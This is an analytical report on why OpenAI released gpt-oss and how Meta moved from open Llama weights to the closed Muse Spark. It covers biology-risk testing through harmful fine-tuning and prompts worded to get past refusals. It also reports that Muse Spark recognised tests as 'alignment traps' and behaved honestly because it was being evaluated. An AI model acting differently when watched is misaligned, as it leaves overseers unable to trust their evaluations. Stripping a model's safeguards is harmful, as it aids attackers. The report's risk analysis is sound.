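Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an updated R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, though often by a small margin. On most of the tests, at least one Chinese model came close to the fine-tuned version or matched the ordinary one. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly, but not significantly, to what open models could do in biology.

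This conclusion depended partly on timing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss for OpenAI and found it generally better than R1-0528. On SecureBio's automated tests, it led by about three to five points, even when R1 could browse the web. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out in July, after SecureBio had finished, and in OpenAI's own follow-up tests, they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The conclusion would have had weaker support if OpenAI had released the model in June, as first planned, but there is no sign that it delayed the release for this reason.

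The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the Chinese models for harm. It got around their refusals with carefully worded prompts, and in most tests they had no web access. With harmful fine-tuning and web access, those models would probably have scored higher, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss even smaller than OpenAI estimated. But if OpenAI misjudged whether gpt-oss itself could reach High, it probably underestimated the risk. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss might have scored higher with more and better training data, more elaborate software around the model, or the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training, and an attacker can spend years trying all of these.

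The *International AI Safety Report* considered filtering training data a promising defence. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous material from the training data and cut some general biology data roughly in half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had made no such cut, so the cut gave gpt-oss little visible protection. This isn't strong evidence against filtering in general, because halving ordinary biology text is a much cruder measure than removing everything dangerous.

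The researchers also saw a problem with judging each release only by what it adds. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best existing open model, a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level. The researchers argue that developers should also assess a model's absolute danger, as OpenAI did by asking whether its model could reach the High threshold.

### What the outside reviewers wanted changed

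OpenAI showed an early draft of the study and some unpublished details to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. The reviewers worried that a model could have seen ProtocolQA's procedures in training, because they are on the internet. In response, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, a test built from procedures that scientists had used in their own labs and never posted online.

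OpenAI also published the three urgent recommendations it rejected, with its reasons. The reviewers wanted it to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best result. OpenAI had done this on some of the tests and expected little gain from doing it on the rest. The reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the danger threshold because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping ProtocolQA helped OpenAI's case for release because the model had failed it, but the model also fell short on the new test.

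The remaining disagreement was over the reviewers' request for a combined score, in which an open model would answer the questions that closed models refuse, to show what an attacker gains from having both. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refused these test questions, most of which are harmless, so the score would reveal little about real malicious tasks. It was right about the tests, but this is a serious limitation of them. Much of an open model's appeal to an attacker is that nobody can make it refuse, and harmless questions can't measure how much that helps.

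OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss after release. OpenAI can use the findings to improve its next model, and people who deploy gpt-oss can learn about its problems from them.

### OpenAI's other reasons

The safety study explains why OpenAI thought it could release a model, but not why it wanted to. On launch day, Altman said he was excited for the world to build on open AI "created in the United States, based on democratic values". Later that month, he told CNBC more plainly that without a release from OpenAI, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He called this an important factor in the decision, though not the only one.

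Wallace and colleagues' comparison models included an example of the problem, a research tool from the American search company Perplexity that apparently ran on R1. A company that builds on a Chinese model can run the weights itself, so it does not have to send anything to China. But its engineers learn to work with that model and adapt their software to it, and may look to the same developer for the next version.

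OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models in detail in the safety study, but Goldman reports that the company declined to compare it with DeepSeek or Qwen on ordinary benchmarks and left that to others. This suited OpenAI, which wanted to show that gpt-oss was hardly more dangerous than its Chinese rivals but didn't want to draw attention to the possibility that it might be only slightly more useful.

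In April, Lightcap gave customer demand as the reason. Start-ups and developers had told OpenAI that they wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, control response times, run models on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Before launch, OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the telecoms company Orange, the data company Snowflake and AI Sweden, a national research centre, all plausible customers for an open model. But businesses had wanted to keep their data in-house for years, and Meta's Llama models had served some of them since 2023. Customer demand therefore explains why a release was attractive, but it explains the 2025 timing much less well.

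OpenAI also argued that open models help smaller organisations and poorer countries that can't afford proprietary ones. In 2020, it had cited the needs of small firms as a reason to offer an API instead. Both arguments can be true, because gpt-oss-20b needs less than a twentieth of GPT-3's memory. By 2025, small firms could run a useful model themselves, although other developers had made that possible well before OpenAI did.

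Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described open models as "complementary" to the company's other products. In economics, a complement is a product that becomes more valuable when another gets cheaper or better, as printers do when ink gets cheaper. A hospital might run gpt-oss on patient records that can't leave the building and pay for a stronger model to help with its research. If the free model gets the hospital started with AI, OpenAI may sell more of the paid one. OpenAI made it easy to switch from gpt-oss to its paid models by designing gpt-oss to work with the same request format as its paid API. It also recommended the paid models to developers who wanted images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform.

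For a developer who needs only text and moderate ability, though, gpt-oss can replace a paid model. OpenAI was presumably willing to lose that revenue because it was going to lose much of it anyway to models developers could already download, such as R1 and Qwen. A company gives up little by releasing something its competitors also give away, and it gets to influence which tools developers learn. Mira Murati made a similar argument inside OpenAI in 2022.

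Chinese competition best fits the timing of OpenAI's return to open weights. Altman changed his public position eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, whereas people had wanted private, customisable models for years.

### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft had a stake in the decision because it had paid for rights to OpenAI's models, but it didn't obstruct gpt-oss. Its cloud service Azure was among the launch partners, and on launch day Microsoft brought a version of the smaller gpt-oss model to Windows.

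On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring. It allows OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria, which the announcement did not define. The criteria probably set an upper limit on capability, since Microsoft would lose more from the free release of OpenAI's best models than from the release of weak ones. The companies presented the permission as new, which suggests that their earlier contract had restricted open releases. OpenAI had already released gpt-oss by then, but Microsoft may have agreed to that release separately.

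### After gpt-oss

OpenAI has published several more sets of weights since August 2025, all for narrow purposes. On 29 October, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models. A website operator writes down its rules, and the model checks whether a message breaks them. OpenAI has also posted circuit-sparsity, a research model with 0.4 billion parameters, on Hugging Face. In 2026, it released Privacy Filter, which finds and masks personal details in text. OpenAI intended it for companies that want to clean large amounts of data on their own machines, and licensed it under Apache 2.0 like the others.

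None of these is a successor to gpt-oss. In August 2026, OpenAI's help page still listed only gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI still didn't offer either through its own API. Between July and early November, it launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and several variants, and described none of them as open-weight. During that period it also signed a public letter in support of open models, as Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) reported. Fifteen months after gpt-oss, OpenAI's best downloadable general-purpose model was still roughly equal to a cheaper paid model from spring 2025.

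People were still using gpt-oss in April 2026, when Hugging Face showed 7.35 million downloads for gpt-oss-20b and 4.34 million for gpt-oss-120b. The site normally counts downloads over the previous month. The number of users is far smaller because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but lack of interest doesn't explain the absence of a successor.

OpenAI's own safety test might prevent another open-weight release. In July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, the company was already treating ChatGPT agent, a paid product, as having High capability in biology. It could keep selling that product because it controlled the servers. Wallace and colleagues warned that at the current pace even small open models might reach High, and that continued safe releases would probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. As Chinese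 open models improve, OpenAI can more easily argue that another release would add little to what is already available. But a model good enough to compete with them is also more likely to cross the High threshold after fine-tuning. OpenAI would then have to find safeguards that withstand attackers, change its rule, or keep the model closed. It has no commercial reason to hurry, because it would rather sell its newest models.

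## Why did Meta become the leading advocate of open weights?

In May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT, a model with the same number of parameters (175 billion). Anyone could download the smaller versions, but Meta screened applicants for the largest one, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Meta also published its engineers' log of the training run, including hardware failures. That November it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, but quickly withdrew it after researchers found that it routinely gave biased or inaccurate information (Fortune, 2023).

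Meta was still treating language models as research, much as it had with RoBERTa in 2019. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, later spelled Llama, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Its researchers reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size, so a good language model could now run on a single graphics card. No Meta product used LLaMA yet. Researchers could apply for the weights, again for non-commercial work only, and within days somebody leaked them. According to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*, copies appeared on the forum 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

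### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA (US Senate, 2023). They thought Meta should have expected the leak, and they found no sign in the model's documentation that the company had considered the consequences. They also complained that LLaMA would do almost anything a user asked. ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while posing as someone's son, but LLaMA wrote it.

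The senators had little evidence that LLaMA had done any harm. They mentioned people who had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA, which its makers took down after it gave out wrong information. Their worst examples involved ChatGPT, which was closed, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They also accepted that open models help researchers find weaknesses and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Their main objection, which didn't depend on past misuse, was that a released model stays available to criminals for good, whereas a company can change a closed model when people abuse it.

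VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks later, Meta made a better model available to nearly everyone.

### Llama 2 and the 700-million-user clause

Zuckerberg had started to describe openness as a business strategy in April 2023. The Stack reported that he told investors most companies training large language models had business models that led them to keep their work closed. He said Meta could help build an open alternative, and if much of the industry standardised on it, other companies would find it easier to connect their products with Meta's. In May, the technology newsletter Stratechery concluded that Meta sensed an opportunity in open source but wasn't yet sure how to use it.

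Meta responded with Llama 2, which it released for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023, when OpenAI and Google were keeping their models confidential (Fortune, 2023). The largest version had 70 billion parameters. Meta had also fine-tuned chat versions to refuse harmful requests, which addressed one of the senators' complaints, although others could remove the refusals with further training.

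The following week, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), Zuckerberg told investors that adoption of the first LLaMA had vastly exceeded his expectations and "really spurred us to go do Llama 2". He didn't mention the leak, but Meta had approved only researchers, so many of the users must have been running leaked copies. Some of them stored the weights in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation, so that the model would run on a laptop. Zuckerberg gave this as an example of outside work that might cut Meta's own computing costs, so the leak had in effect shown Meta a benefit of open release before Llama 2.

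The new licence was free for almost everybody. But any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A start-up that grew past the threshold later did not need one, so the clause affected only a handful of companies.

Zuckerberg explained the clause as a way to charge the big cloud providers. If Microsoft, Amazon or Google was going to resell Llama as a service, he thought Meta "should get some portion of the revenue". The clause doesn't quite fit that explanation, because it applied to companies with many users, whether or not they resold the model. A small hosting company could sell access to Llama 2 without owing Meta anything, while TikTok's owner would have needed permission to use the model at all. *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update*, by the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives,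 described the clause as a way to stop Meta's main competitors from using the model for free, which seems closer to its effect.

Meta also prohibited all licensees from putting Llama to certain uses and, until mid-2024, from using its outputs to improve other companies' language models. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the Llama 3 licence, a licensee that sues Meta for intellectual property infringement over the model or its outputs automatically loses the licence. When Meta published Muse Glimmer under the standard Apache 2.0 licence in 2026, Willison welcomed it as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old".

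### Was Llama open source?

Zuckerberg called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, disagreed that same month because Meta restricts how people can use the model, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*. Llama 2's licence excluded particular people and particular purposes, which the initiative's definition forbids.

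The dispute widened in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI that also requires detailed information about the training data. Meta rejected it, saying that no single definition of open-source AI existed.

Meta had a legal reason to say little about its data, because a developer that publishes a full list of pirated sources makes the next lawsuit much easier to bring. Authors led by the novelist Richard Kadrey sued Meta in 2023 for training Llama on their books, which it had downloaded from "shadow libraries", online collections of pirated works. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta first tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million, but found that publishers generally didn't hold the necessary rights. Meta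 won on the training claim, but the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and that other companies training on protected books would often be breaking the law.

Calling Llama 2 "open source" made little practical difference to most users, though the Open Source Initiative was right that it did not meet the definition. A small company could use Llama 2 to run a chatbot on its own machines, and OpenAI offered nothing comparable at the time. But Meta gained from the label, because programmers think well of open source, and it kept powers that an open-source licence would have required it to give up.

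### The July 2024 essay

By the summer of 2024, Meta had spent two years making its releases larger and easier to get.

| Release | Largest version | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, May 2022 | 175 billion parameters | Approved researchers |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 65 billion | Approved researchers, until the leak |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 70 billion | Anyone below 700 million users |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 70 billion | Anyone below 700 million users |
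| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 405 billion | Anyone below 700 million users |

Meta presented the largest Llama 3.1 model as the first open model to match the best closed ones. Zuckerberg published his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) on the same day. He began with the history of Unix, an operating system that several large companies developed in their own closed versions. Linux, a free alternative, started out behind them but caught up because it was cheaper and so many people could modify it. It now runs most of the world's servers. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way.

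The comparison with Linux is weak in one respect, because Llama couldn't survive without Meta. Thousands of programmers write Linux together, and their changes go back into the shared version, so the project can survive the loss of any one sponsor. Nobody outside Meta trained Llama. People could build tools around it, compress it and fine-tune it, but the next version depended on Meta's willingness to spend billions on another training run.

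Zuckerberg's case to developers was mostly about independence. With their own copy of a model, they could fine-tune it or distil it into a smaller one, keep sensitive data to themselves and stop worrying about a supplier's next change. He also put the cost of running the 405-billion-parameter model at about half that of using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, though he didn't show the calculation. He expected open models to become the long-term standard, so developers' work on Llama would keep its value. That last argument depended on Meta continuing to publish its best models. Entrepreneur reported that Zuckerberg also thought Meta's models would have to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard.

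Meta would also gain independence from its rivals. Zuckerberg wrote that one of his formative experiences had been building products under Apple's rules. Facebook and Instagram reach much of their audience through iPhones, and Apple decides what apps may do there. He had complained to investors about this a year earlier, citing App Tracking Transparency, a 2021 change that made apps ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Meta had estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. If AI became the next platform and a competitor owned the best models, Meta might be in the same position again.

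But Meta could have avoided that by building a good model and keeping it private. Zuckerberg argued for releasing it because a model used by only one company would not attract outside tools, efficiency improvements or chips designed to run it well, and would be displaced, as the closed versions of Unix were. He added that competition was so intense that releasing any one model would not give away a lasting lead. He also wrote that Meta had saved billions by publishing its data-centre designs through the Open Compute Project, because suppliers then standardised on them.

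Mark Zuckerberg's most convincing point was that Meta doesn't sell access to models. Giving GPT-4 away would have destroyed much of OpenAI's income. Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024) reported $131.9 billion in advertising revenue for 2023, about 98% of the company's $134.9 billion total. None of that advertising revenue depended on keeping Llama private. Cheaper AI could even help Meta, since its apps and advertising tools use a great deal of it.

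The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports sceptics' less flattering view that Meta had come late to the AI race and wanted to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. Both accounts can be true. A company that is behind and earns its money elsewhere loses little by giving its model away, and makes it harder for the leaders to compete.

### Would open models be safer?

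Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. He divided the dangers into unintentional and intentional harm. Unintentional harm includes bad medical advice from a chatbot and, in the longer term, a system that pursues its goals in ways nobody wanted. On unintentional harm, he used the familiar argument for open-source software that more people can inspect it and so find more faults.

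That case depends on fixes reaching the people who need them. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a patch and responsible administrators install it. A hospital running Llama 2 could likewise switch to Llama 3 when the newer model gave better answers. But an attacker would keep whichever version was most useful, with the refusals trained out. Blumenthal and Hawley had raised this objection a year earlier, and more scrutiny doesn't answer it. Outsiders who discover how to remove a model's safeguards also help attackers, unless the developer can use the findings to make the next model's safeguards harder to remove.

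Zuckerberg therefore used a different argument for intentional harm. He distinguished individuals and small groups from states. He argued that models learn from material that is mostly on the internet already, so the test for a release should be whether the model helps someone do more damage than a search engine would. Meta had run tests of this kind on Llama 3. In one, small teams spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well, and Meta found no significant difference between their plans. This is decent evidence for releasing Llama 3, although the test covered only planning an attack, not building a working weapon. It does not show that a much stronger model would be safe to release.

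Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to invent new kinds of harm. He replied that wide deployment would let larger actors, with more computing power, hold smaller ones in check. He pointed out that Meta already does this on its social networks, where its AI systems catch scammers and spammers.

Meta runs the networks in this example, so it can see suspicious accounts and close them. A developer gives up that kind of control by publishing weights. The argument is also much stronger in some fields than in others. A bank with better AI than its attackers can find its own weaknesses first and fix them overnight. More computing power helps a government less against a new virus, the case Dario Amodei raised in 2026. Defenders could also, in principle, rent strong models from closed developers without attackers getting the weights. Zuckerberg would answer that a few companies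 would then decide who gets to defend themselves. Fortune (2025) quotes his essay's warning about the concentration of power in a small number of companies. That worry is serious, but it doesn't resolve the biological problem.

Some people wanted American models closed to keep them from China. Zuckerberg thought this would fail because the weights fit on a thumb drive, foreign spies are good at their work and most technology companies are poorly protected against them. He argued that China would get the models anyway, while universities and start-ups in the United States would not. His argument is strong when applied to a determined government but much weaker when applied to ordinary criminals, who would find it far harder to steal weights from Meta than to download them.

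### What Zuckerberg told investors

Investors wanted to know why Meta was spending so heavily on AI models it gave away. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected up to $40 billion in capital expenditure that year, much of it for AI, and that the strategy had puzzled many people who followed Meta. Zuckerberg gave his fullest explanation on the 1 February 2024 earnings call.

Mark Zuckerberg described a long-standing policy of publishing general infrastructure and keeping products private. Meta would publish Llama, as it had published PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI systems, but not the code for Instagram. He expected outside developers to make Llama safer and cheaper to run. If Llama became an industry standard, he argued, Meta could adopt other people's innovations more easily because they would already work with its systems. He said openness also helped with recruiting,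 since researchers like to work on things that others will use. And other open models would exist whatever Meta did, so he thought Meta might as well be the leader.

Each of these benefits was real to some degree, though none is easy to quantify. Outsiders had found real savings through quantisation, and at Meta's scale a small gain in efficiency was worth a lot of money. On the Meta (2024) call that April, Zuckerberg said he expected the models to keep improving through open-source contributions. By November 2024, Fortune was reporting more than 600 million downloads of Llama models. Such counts include many repeats, but Llama had clearly become a common choice. Meta was using it in the assistant on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in its smart glasses and in writing tools for advertisers.

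The reasons Zuckerberg gave investors were nearly all commercial, and he mentioned safety mainly as something outside scrutiny would improve. His public essay five months later put more weight on freedom and the good of the world. The two accounts are compatible. He never hid the commercial reasons, since earnings calls are public and the essay has a section on why openness is good for Meta.

### Money from hosts

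Mark Zuckerberg had also been fairly open about hosting revenue. When he explained the licence terms to investors in July 2023, he said Meta had begun making deals with companies that would resell Llama, but he didn't expect much money from them in the near term. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, added that Llama wouldn't have its own revenue line in the accounts.

The deals attracted more attention in March 2025, when a newly unredacted filing in the Kadrey case stated that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" earned by companies hosting Llama. The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* notes that the filing doesn't name the companies. Meta's published list of hosting partners included Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia, but the companies on it didn't necessarily pay Meta. The US District Court for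 the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025) let Meta keep its partners' names secret, but not its spending on generative AI or its revenue estimates.

Meta expected generative AI to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025, and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed in the Kadrey case, called Llama part of a calculated bet on enormous profits. The authors suing Meta had a reason to stress this, because copying for commercial purposes is harder to defend as fair use. The figures cover all of Meta's generative AI, so they don't show how much would come from hosts. Even if hosting had supplied the whole $3 billion, that would have been about 2% of Meta's 2023 revenue.

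So Zuckerberg left out a side income when he wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, but he was right about the main point. The ten-year forecast matters more because it shows that Meta was giving models away expecting very large profits from AI, most of which presumably had to come from its own products.

### The conditions he attached

Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. In January 2024 he told The Verge that Meta would lean towards open source as long as that made sense and was responsible, and that he didn't want to be locked into doing something just because he had said he would.

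Zuckerberg was more specific in April, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview he gave around the launch of Llama 3. He said Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He replied that any product can behave badly, and that what mattered was whether Meta could mitigate the behaviour once it appeared. That principle is sensible, but it left the decision entirely to the company and gave outsiders no way to tell when Meta had reached its limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at least named the dangerous abilities OpenAI was looking for.

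Patel also asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop. Zuckerberg said yes, as long as doing so helped Meta, and reasoned that outside improvements could save the company billions in running costs. He could imagine the model itself becoming more of the product, though he didn't think it had yet. That would make the economics trickier, because Meta would be turning its own product into a cheap commodity.

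The essay three months later included neither condition. Developers who read only the essay could easily have concluded that Meta had committed to open releases permanently, and some would have planned their products around that. The interview was a better guide to what Meta would do in 2025, when Zuckerberg began to warn that the company would have to be careful about what it released.

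## Why did Meta turn cautious in 2025 and release weights again in 2026?

Meta first put limits on its own releases into writing in February 2025, in its Frontier AI Framework. It had agreed to do so at the Seoul AI summit the year before, where developers promised to define the risks they would treat as intolerable. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each area, Meta listed scenarios, such as a model helping people of low or moderate skill obtain known weapons, and said what it would do with a model that contributed to one.

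| Risk level | What the model could do | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a listed scenario | Stop development, limit access to a few experts, guard against theft |
| High | Help significantly, without enabling the whole scenario | Keep the model internal until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release possible |

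Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* reported the responses. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* gives the definition of critical risk, which depends heavily on the word "uniquely". If attackers can already get the same help from another model, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable anything. A company whose models trail the best will therefore seldom reach the top risk level.

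The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release and contrasted it with the company's promotion of open source. The group also criticized the framework for covering only misuse and ignoring catastrophes that AI agents might cause. Still, the framework made somewhat more specific a reservation that Mark Zuckerberg had struggled to explain in April 2024, when he said Meta might keep a model closed after a "qualitative change" in its abilities.

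### Llama 4 and the new lab

Two months later, Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It also previewed a third, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training, but never released it. Fortune (2026) reports that critics accused Meta of training the models on test questions, which a Meta executive denied. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version of Maverick in a public ranking where people vote on chatbots' answers, so the score didn't reflect the version developers could download. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) later described Llama's reception as middling, both among users and in independent rankings.

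Meta's strategy, as well as its reputation, suffered when DeepSeek and Alibaba gave away better models than Llama. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that openness would lead outside developers to gather around Llama and improve it, and they now had less reason to do that.

In June 2025 Zuckerberg restarted Meta's AI effort. The company agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In mid-July, the New York Times reported that Wang and a few senior colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta replied that its position on open source was unchanged and that it would keep training a mix of open and closed models. The reply was accurate but incomplete, because Meta had never published everything, but it had released the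 weights of its main model, Llama, and the reported discussion was about making the main model closed.

### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was now in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. He mentioned open source once, saying that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

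Zuckerberg's 2025 letter was only slightly more cautious than his 2024 interviews. He had always reserved the right to hold a model back, but he now expected the dangerous models he had treated as hypothetical in 2024. The letter differed more from his July 2024 essay, which called open source necessary for a good future with AI and argued that it would be safer than the alternative. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

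Zuckerberg didn't name any danger that publishing weights would create. Nolan lists one candidate, Zuckerberg's warning that AI could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society". But in the letter, that warning is about what people will use superintelligence for, and a closed model can replace workers just as an open one can. Zuckerberg also didn't refer to Meta's framework, which had named specific dangers less than six months earlier.

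On the earnings call that day, he told investors that his thinking hadn't changed much and that Meta would keep publishing leading models, but not everything. He repeated the point about safety and added that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, which made him wonder whether publishing them would mainly help competitors.

That last reason is commercial, and Zuckerberg had left it out of the letter. It is also hard to reconcile with his decision a year earlier to publish the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was already too big for most people's machines. The new lab is the most likely explanation for the change. He was now paying for a team that he expected to take the lead, and a leading developer has more to lose by giving its models away.

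### Muse Spark launches closed

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but did not release the weights. The public could use it on the web and in the Meta AI app, and selected customers got a preview of the API. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months of work on new training methods that could match Llama 4 Maverick's performance with less than a tenth of the computing power.

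Meta cited safety concerns for withholding the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). The company's safety documents partly support that reason. Meta attributed the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training, and guardrails in the system around the model. It found the risks to be within safe margins "given its deployment context", and in the full safety report Meta (2026) called them acceptable "for release in Meta AI". Meta had tested whether its app was safe enough, so the results provide little evidence about the safety of the weights without the surrounding guardrails.

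Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that a nearly final version of Muse Spark recognised it was under evaluation more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model called some scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta followed up, found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and decided to launch. If a model behaves worse in use than in tests, Meta can correct it more easily on its own servers, so Apollo's finding is a stronger argument against publishing the weights than against opening the app.

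The tests followed an updated policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covered loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction. This addition filled at least part of the gap the Center for AI Policy had criticised.

Meta didn't present the closure as permanent. On launch day Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Meanwhile, Meta began selling access to its models. In July it launched Muse Spark 1.1, which Zuckerberg promoted as a strong model at very low cost. The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts* reported that Muse Spark 1.2 and a programming assistant followed in August, with a cheapest tier of 20 cents per million output tokens for customers who let Meta use their data. Meta had no such sales to lose in 2024. Advertising still paid for nearly everything,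 but if Meta released Muse Spark's weights, they would now compete with the access it was selling.

### The essay of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The 2025 letter had treated publishing a model as a risk to manage, but he now saw the greatest danger in withholding one. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss.

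He argues that nobody can build a single superintelligence that is benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to favour some people over others. Democracies deal with conflicting interests by letting people and institutions check each other, and he wants the same for AI, with many people directing many systems. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often hire better help.

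The lawyer example suits his argument unusually well because a court has two sides, a judge and rules that both sides must follow, so equally capable lawyers offset each other's advantage. But someone can release a virus without first having to overcome an equally equipped opponent.

The argument also supports wide access more directly than open weights. Billions of people could have a superintelligent lawyer through a free app while Meta kept the model on its own servers. Much of the essay describes such a product, a free or cheap personal agent with a private mode in which even Meta can't see the user's information. When Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous course would be for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, he means models that the public can't use at all. He repeated the complaint in September, calling it "quite dangerous" to train more advanced models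 without releasing them. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he wanted wide access but not all of it open.

The difference between an app and a copy of the weights matters a great deal to people worried about concentrated power, because Meta can change or withdraw its app, which leaves users poorly placed to act as a check on the company. Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, raises the related objection that personal superintelligence needs enormous infrastructure. This favours the largest companies, so Zuckerberg's plan might concentrate even more power in a few platforms.

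Zuckerberg's discussion of self-improving AI strengthens that objection. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If it ran on 2% of the world's computing capacity, it would have about twice the effective capacity of everyone else combined. Giving everyone else last year's weights would do little to close that gap, because they would still lack the computers. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on those companies keeping that commitment.

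### Hackers and viruses

Zuckerberg's best argument in the essay is about cybersecurity. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses in their own systems. He repeats his 2024 argument about the security of open-source software and cites a recent incident at Hugging Face in which defenders used open models to patch vulnerabilities. He expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

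Until that happens, an attacker needs only one weakness, while a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment has to find the money and staff to replace it. Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need a head start. He proposes that leading labs lend engineers to the government and share intermediate versions of new models during training, so that officials can repair important systems before the public gets access. This would help without delaying a release by much, but it would help a power grid more than a dentist's office. It would also give the government an advantage that he elsewhere wants individuals to have.

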